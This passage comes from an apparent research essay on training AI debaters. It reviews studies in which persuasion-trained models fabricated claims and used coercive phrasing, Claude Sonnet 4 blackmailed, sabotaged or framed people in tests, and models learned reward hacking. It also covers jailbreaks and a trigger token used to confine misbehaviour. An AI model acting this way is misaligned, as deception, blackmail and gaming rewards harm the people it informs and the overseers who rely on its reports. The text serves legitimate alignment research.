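In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. Each model wrote competing messages about a real product, candidate or news article. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, then commented on the messages and chose between them. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the message that most of the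 20 preferred. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head votes against the original model.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
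|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Models usually made more false claims as they became more successful, but the link is weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation, 57%, came from a Qwen model that had made almost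 no gains with customers, and it amounts to about 15 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. On social media, Llama became both more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The models gained at least as much support in elections as before, but on average their political disinformation did not increase. With both audiences, misrepresentation rose in sales and populist rhetoric rose in campaigns. The behavior the reward selected therefore depended partly on the audience, as it did when the debate critic quibbled before one judge and bluffed before a weaker one.

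One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only this pitch and a rival's, so they could not tell that the claim was unsupported, and the rival could not comment on it. Competition between sellers is therefore not enough to make a debate. Like the simulated customers, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the problem if such users supplied the reward.

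Reinforcement learning produced a much larger change in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). The experimenters rewarded Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters only for how far they shifted a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the 8-billion-parameter model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

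A model can fabricate more just by making more claims of every kind, but that would not explain the coercive language, or why the models used false information more consistently when they trained with the stubborn receiver than with a neutral one. If honest arguments rarely persuade a listener, they receive little reward, and training strengthens whatever else works. A person seems unlikely to change their mind because someone urged them to update their belief. The phrase may have exploited a weakness of the receiver, much as the lone solver's fake reviews exploited one in the mathematics judge.

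### Persuading people in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The experimenters extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a model with web search rate each one for accuracy. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

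They tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. The second method does not change the persuading model's parameters, so it shows only which replies are selected for their predicted effect on a listener, out of those the model already writes.

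The table shows how each change affected persuasion and the proportion of accurate claims. The first two rows are for Llama models.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a Llama model to fabricate information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

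The first and third rows fit a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the fourth is evidence against the simplest explanation for it, that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The instruction to fabricate did not increase persuasion, and across all the experimental conditions, false claims added no detectable persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues took the total number of claims into account. However, the instruction raised the proportion of false claims only slightly, so the test of that instruction would have missed a modest benefit from lying.

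The number of claims mattered much more. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral appeals, or on drawing out the listener's own views first, did worse than the plain request. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

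A model that has only a few reliable facts about a policy will probably garble or invent some if it has to supply 25. Hackenburg and colleagues favour this explanation, in which inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. In the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, about seven times as many, and 15.5 true claims instead of 4.7, about three times as many.

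### An expert's manner without an expert's care

These results suggest that a persuasive character need not resemble a salesman. An audience that responds to facts favours text that looks like an explainer wrote it, so a truth-seeking expert who knows many facts should do well with that audience. But a careless imitation of the expert might do equally well.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and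 it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because there were few groups and the two counts are closely related. In the more convincing analysis of individual conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the listener's feeling of having learned a lot. The share of claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

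If listeners cannot tell careful experts from careless ones, their approval does not depend on accuracy. When both kinds of expert make the same number of claims, rewarding approval would not change the balance between them set by the corpus and prompt. But a careless expert can keep making claims after a careful one has run out of facts, so a reward that favours more claims also favours carelessness.

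The AI succeeded with fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders used, but also fewer hedges, so its style was neither loud nor especially candid. Removing advertising from a corpus would do little to reduce this style, and the quality filters described earlier would make it more common because they keep encyclopedic and academic prose. The model may or may not also learn the care that usually goes with such prose. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train the AI on its success with listeners in these 2026 experiments, so their results show which style an audience would reward, not which one training would produce.

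A smaller study suggests that perceived persuasiveness can also diverge from sound argument. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had 13 students and nine language model systems take part in 192 debates on British politics. When crowdworkers compared excerpts, all nine systems ranked above every student. But in a ranking based on who won under formal rules of argument, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two systems that crowdworkers ranked highest, which could retrieve supporting material from a database, fell to 13th and 14th.

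However, the formal ranking is a doubtful measure of reasoning. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing its own, and each system judged for itself whether it had done so. A truth-seeking debater that admitted a good objection would lose to a stubborn one. The study also covered a single topic and did not test whether the differences between the rankings were larger than chance would produce. It supports the distinction between sounding persuasive and arguing well, but it cannot show how much weight a reward would put on each.

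### Finetuning on persuasive text

Other experiments add persuasive text directly, which is closer to changing the corpus. In a forerunner of these experiments, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Singla and colleagues collected 180 million posts from company accounts on Twitter. They paired posts from the same account that were similar in content and no more than 45 days apart, but where one had clearly more likes. They then trained models on 1.57 million of these pairs to turn the less popular post into the more popular one. They report that the models were more persuasive than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were 13 to 100 times as large, and that the skill carried over from Twitter to websites and debates.

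That transfer matters here because nobody answers an advertisement, yet training on advertising apparently helped with argument. But a like shows that a post pleased someone, not that it changed a belief. Many of the paired posts also said nearly the same thing, so the models had more opportunity to learn wording and presentation than to learn which evidence to leave out. The result is better evidence that a persuasive manner transfers between kinds of text than that a persuasive character does.

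Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured people's attitudes before and after they read a text. The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still declined to write persuasively, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments, and finally trained it to prefer the more effective of two arguments for the same claim. Each of 835 Americans read ten texts from one source, on issues such as statehood for Puerto Rico.

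| Source of the texts | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model after conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Same model after claim-argument pairs | 0.178 |
| Same model after preference training | 0.185 |

Training on the pairs raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference training added only 0.03. The baseline was the conspiracy-trained model, not the original Llama, so part of the gain could be recovery from damage that the conspiracy websites had done to the model's writing. The model was also instructed to give truthful and honest opinions during the conspiracy stage and to write more persuasive text during the next, so it may have learned to follow the new instructions as well as the new examples. The GPT-4 result is puzzling, because it matches neutral text in the raw averages but comes out ahead in a supplementary analysis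 at all three levels of initial agreement examined. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they measured persuasion but not accuracy.

In the UK experiments of 2025, by contrast, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made Llama models more accurate but no more persuasive. Those models had not been through a conspiracy stage and were already following instructions to persuade, so they may have had less room to become more persuasive. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than most of those being trained, which could explain the gain in accuracy. The effect of persuasive text evidently depends on its source. A model can learn facts as well as technique from a well-informed writer's successful arguments, but it may learn only technique from a company's most popular posts.

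### What a rebuttal would change

An audience listening to a single persuader resembles a debate judge in that its approval is the reward and no answer key corrects it. A simulated audience, like a frozen judge, also does not become warier of a trick it has seen before. Unlike the judge, though, the audience hears from no opponent with the knowledge and motive to expose a false claim. Participants in the political conversations could object, but most knew less about the issue than the model did.

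Suppose a claim that nobody challenges moves the judge by g, and a claim that the opponent exposes costs the speaker L. If the opponent exposes a false claim with probability e, the claim is worth

(1 − e)g − eL

on average. A false claim is then better than silence only while e is below g/(g + L). If exposure costs ten times what a claim gains, that limit is about 9%. And if the speaker has a true claim of equal force available, any chance of exposure makes the true one better, provided the judge never believes an objection to it. When judges do fall for false objections, as some did in the debate experiments, true claims keep their advantage only if exposure is likelier for false claims than for true ones.

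This protection weakens when the speaker makes many claims. If a speaker makes 37 claims, 11 of them false, and the opponent's word limit leaves room to answer only three, the opponent can expose at most 27% of the false ones. That is still enough to deter lying if the penalty for exposure is as large as in the example, but not if the judge just ignores the exposed claims and counts the rest. Both the speaker and the opponent therefore need length limits.

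A rebuttal could also reveal what a persuader left out. The accuracy checks in these studies scored only the claims a persuader made, so a message that cited only favourable evidence could have been scored as fully accurate. Reward could therefore have made the models more selective without changing their measured accuracy.

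## Changing the starting weights on purpose

A judge who can't tell a careful expert from a careless one won't make a debater more careful, so a developer may want a careful debater from the start. Adding or removing a character's text changes its share in the Bayesian formula, and changing which cues go with that text changes its salience. Further training of the assistant can also shift the prior weight directly. The experiments below mostly tested assistants' general behavior, so applying their results to debate takes some guesswork.

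### Adding examples to the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how pretraining text about AI systems affects an assistant's choices. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic stories, news reports and papers, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI acted well in the synthetic text for one model and badly in the text for the other.

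In each test question, the model chose between two actions as an AI assistant, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
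| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more than removing discussion of AI. In many of the added documents, an AI considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it, whereas the filtered training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice. The additions lowered average scores on capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

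Adding 1% to a corpus barely changes the share of any broad character, so the effect probably comes from salience. Suppose text about AIs facing such choices makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and the AI chooses badly in 45% of it. Adding ten times as much text in which the AI always chooses well lowers that 45% to about 4%.

A developer could use the same method for debate. In the earlier invented corpus, explainers had a weight of 23% after the phrase "convince the judge". Adding 1% more encyclopedia text would raise that by less than half a percentage point. But if the added 1% showed candid debaters instead, and used the phrase as often as the advocates' text does, explainers and candid debaters would together have a weight of 43%. Ordinary quality filtering doesn't add text that shows candid debaters.

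The effect of the good examples persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a developer trains the model on selected documents. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same good or bad examples, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. The good examples still led to better answers on the original multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either kind of example generally did as well as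 or better than the model without midtraining, with little consistent difference between the two. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, none of the three models was clearly better on average.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made questions of good conduct more salient, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. If so, a corpus that discusses dishonest debating might help a developer train an honest debater, but it could also have the opposite effect. In preliminary experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack rewards, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease the behaviour. Research papers about debaters who exploit their judges might therefore influence debaters later trained on them.

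### Building one character throughout pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added a new character to the corpus instead of more stories about characters. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, choosing all the harmful ones and an equal amount of harmless text. Each comment assesses the preceding passage against a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. A special marker precedes each comment and later opens the assistant's replies, so the method ties the character closely to one cue.

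The smaller model had 1.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, and the larger had 3 billion parameters and was pretrained on 500 billion. With comments throughout pretraining, the larger model chose the risky action in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model without comments, and 19 points less often than a model that received the same comments only near the end of pretraining. In the smaller model, these reductions were about 2 and 4 points.

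Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that documents added in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as documents added throughout. After post-training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time with late documents and 13.2% with documents added throughout. Their documents closely resembled many of the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues never targeted the moral dilemmas in training. Late documents may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, while values that carry over to new situations may need earlier or broader exposure. The results on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests, fit this explanation fairly well, since late comments alone protected against them at least as well as comments throughout pretraining.

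The gain on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared when the fine-tuning answers expressed the same character as the comments, but not when they were the original answers from the source datasets. A developer who built a truth-seeking character in pretraining and then fine-tuned on generic answers might therefore lose much of the benefit.

Further fine-tuning on chemistry weakened the values of every model, but the models with comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. Protection against jailbreaks was more fragile. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and fell back to 2% when the experimenters mixed in 5% of earlier safety examples. All the post-training was supervised, and Minder and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the character survives reinforcement learning.

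A developer could add similar comments to persuasive text. For example, a comment after a sponsored article on diet might point out that the article cites two favourable trials and omits five others. The model would still learn how the article persuades, but its training text would also include a truth-seeking character's response. Third-person comments had little effect on how well the 1.7-billion-parameter model followed the written values, so the comments should probably be in the assistant's voice. The harder problem is that the model writing the comments would have to know about the missing trials.

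### Labelling text by source or reliability

A developer could label pretraining documents to separate persuasive skill from sincere assertion without removing any text. They might mark one document as a company's product page, another as a defence lawyer's brief and a third as a systematic review. The model would still have to predict all three, but it could learn that claims in briefs are meant to help a client and that claims in systematic reviews usually fit other evidence. At the start of a debate, the developer could supply the label for the kind of writer they want.

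An idealised model would update on a label by Bayes' rule. Suppose a "balanced" label appears on 90% of explainers' documents and 10% of persuaders'. If the label is equally informative among texts that contain "convince the judge", it multiplies the explainers' odds by nine and raises their weight from 23% to 73%. But if the classifier that assigns the labels often mistakes calm advocacy for balance, the rates might be 60% and 40%, and the label would raise the explainers' weight to less than a third. Labelling documents by source avoids having to judge whether each one is balanced, but it is cruder, because a law firm's site may contain both balanced guides and one-sided briefs.

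The toy experiments described earlier, which used tagged equations and meaningless strings that marked reliable definitions, suggest that models can use such labels. At a larger scale, the SafeLM model was trained on harmful text tagged with a special token, but also on filtered and rewritten data, so its results don't isolate the tag's effect. When Minder and colleagues tested SafeLM, it resisted jailbreaks better than their own small models but refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice as often as those models did.

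O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether a label could confine behaviour that training rewards to contexts carrying that label. They added an invented token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave only in a "quarantine" context marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice, with the token in its instructions. When they removed the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same instructions but not trained on those documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still carried over harmless habits from the fine-tuning, such as answering in German.

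They also tested the label with reinforcement learning that directly rewarded dangerous advice. Without protection, misbehaviour rose almost to its maximum on every test. In the model whose documents covered three kinds of misbehaviour, it stayed near the minimum in every run when the token was absent, but appeared when the token was present. This is unusually direct evidence that an association learned before reward training can limit where the rewarded behaviour appears.

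The limit did not always hold, however. After supervised fine-tuning, telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, adding such instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misbehaviour. The method also did not work in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

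A developer could train the assistant to debate under an "advocacy" label and leave the label out when the assistant answers ordinary questions. If the label worked, the assistant would keep an advocate's skill but not advocate by default. However, opening statements and rebuttals might themselves become cues, as the formatting instructions did. The method also would not make the debate more honest, because the judge would still be hearing from an advocate.

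### Fine-tuning a candid expert before debate

Fine-tuning just before debate training can change a debater's prior weight directly. A suitable dataset might contain disagreements between experts who want to reach the right answer. For example, two doctors might disagree about a drug, and one might concede that the trial she relies on excluded older patients. Both would then say what evidence would change their minds. The examples should include a judge and cases where conceding a point loses the debate, or the model may learn to be candid only when it doesn't risk losing.

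Experiments on Claude suggest that the reasons given in such examples matter more than the decisions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame an innocent person to achieve a goal. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which it also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

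A much smaller dataset, 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of Claude's values and character. Leaving out that revision raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%. Expert debates may need similarly careful revision, since a transcript with the right conclusion could still teach poor reasoning.

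Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. A large enough set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but that reward favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking when the environment encourages it, as some debate judges do.

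*Model spec midtraining* is a related method that trains the model on documents explaining its intended behaviour before fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can generalise to different values if the documents give different reasons for the behaviour. For a debater, the documents might explain that it concedes a sound objection because the judge needs the concession, not because conceding sounds polite. Fine-tuning on the same concessions might then generalise to reporting evidence that the opponent has missed.

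This advantage can disappear if even a few of the later examples contradict the earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, to assign ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. They first trained it on documents about a charter that ignores price, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice lowered this to 13%, although the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

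A debate dataset could easily contain 2% of transcripts in which an expert wins by hiding a flaw. The exact threshold probably won't carry over to debate, because crew assignments are much simpler than arguments and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. Their results still show why a developer should test how a debater behaves and not just ask whether it values honesty.

Developers also use character training, which teaches an assistant chosen traits, such as honesty and concern for others, across many situations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a version that rewards such traits. After later fine-tuning on harmful examples, the trained model's score on a misalignment evaluation fell by 0.08, while the original model's fell by 0.36. The original model had no equivalent reinforcement learning, so part of this resistance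 may come from reinforcement learning in general. It is also unclear whether honesty would hold up as well against thousands of rewards for exaggeration as against harmful fine-tuning.

### Asking for the behaviour in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes what a training example implies about the model's character without changing the corpus. Marks and colleagues explain that the developer rewords the training prompt to request the unwanted behaviour, much as the security-course framing did for insecure code. In debate, the prompt could openly ask for a one-sided case.

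Suppose the chance that the Assistant is generally dishonest is 5%. If a dishonest character writes an unrequested one-sided argument 80% of the time and an honest one does so 4% of the time, rewarding a single such argument raises that chance to 51%. If the prompt requests the argument, the rates might be 90% and 75%, and the chance rises only to 6%. But ten independent examples of requested arguments raise it to 25%. Actual training need not add up evidence like this, but the calculation shows why a request that explains most of the behaviour may still fail to keep the chance of dishonesty low over a long run.

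After supervised fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompting limited dangerous advice better than the learned label did and was about as effective on the broader tests. When reward training rewarded only dangerous advice, inoculation prompting failed in at least one run, while the best version of the label held in all of them. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also covered formatting instructions. It can therefore contain behaviour during reward training, but not reliably.

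Training a model beforehand on documents that describe the behaviour as acceptable may not work as well as requesting the behaviour in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports training models on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models appeared to accept this, but still became significantly more misaligned when they learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

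The theory behind inoculation also suggests a risk in prompting debaters to be honest. If a prompt tells the critic to put truth first and the judge rewards it for inventing flaws, each reward reinforces a character that breaks its stated duty. This training could generalise worse than rewarding the same false criticism under a prompt that asks for it. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of the reverse effect. Fine-tuning on the same well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour more when the prompt told the model to be ruthless, presumably because behaving well despite such instructions is stronger evidence of good character.

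An adversarial prompt could therefore protect the assistant's wider character while giving the judge worse arguments. A developer who needs honest arguments would also have to change the reward. Researchers could measure how much each prompt affects the wider character by training matched critics under honest and adversarial prompts and comparing how they summarise evidence outside debate.

### Weaker critics and rewards for other behaviour

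Removing advocacy from the corpus could also remove useful skills. Hostile reviews and cross-examinations show how to find a hidden assumption and keep pressing when the other side avoids the question. A critic trained on little of this text might find an error but mention it too gently for the judge to act on.

A weaker critic can also let its opponent gain reward by lying. Suppose an unchallenged false claim raises a debater's reward by as much as an exposed one lowers it. Lying then lowers the expected reward if the critic exposes 60% of false claims, but raises it if a gentler critic exposes only 40%. An intervention meant to make both debaters more honest could therefore lead the reward to favour a less honest speaker.

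Tice and colleagues found that examples of bad behaviour can be useful when the model also learns to reject them. After post-training, their model with added bad examples misbehaved less than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure may help post-training target bad behaviour. For debate, this is a reason to keep advocates' text and add replies or comments rather than delete it, although their multiple-choice test of conduct does not directly measure a critic's ability to find flaws.

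An honest start may also not last if the judge rewards something else, as happened with the "Honest Broker" critic. If an intervention gives explainers a starting weight of 95%, advocates can still reach equal weight if they consistently win more often. Under the reweighting formula, this takes a win-rate lead of about 6 points with a KL penalty of 0.02, but only 0.3 points with a penalty of 0.001. A better start delays the change and protects against small errors by the judge, but if the penalty is weak, it gives little protection against a large and persistent bias.

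Baines and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without writing out its reasoning, training on the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% with fine-tuning but by only 8% with reinforcement learning. The charter's choice was always the cheapest crew in training, so the reward never favoured one over the other. The models still came to prefer the cheapest crew when the two conflicted. A debate reward could likewise weaken candour without punishing it if confident and candid arguments win equally often in training and confidence is easier to learn.
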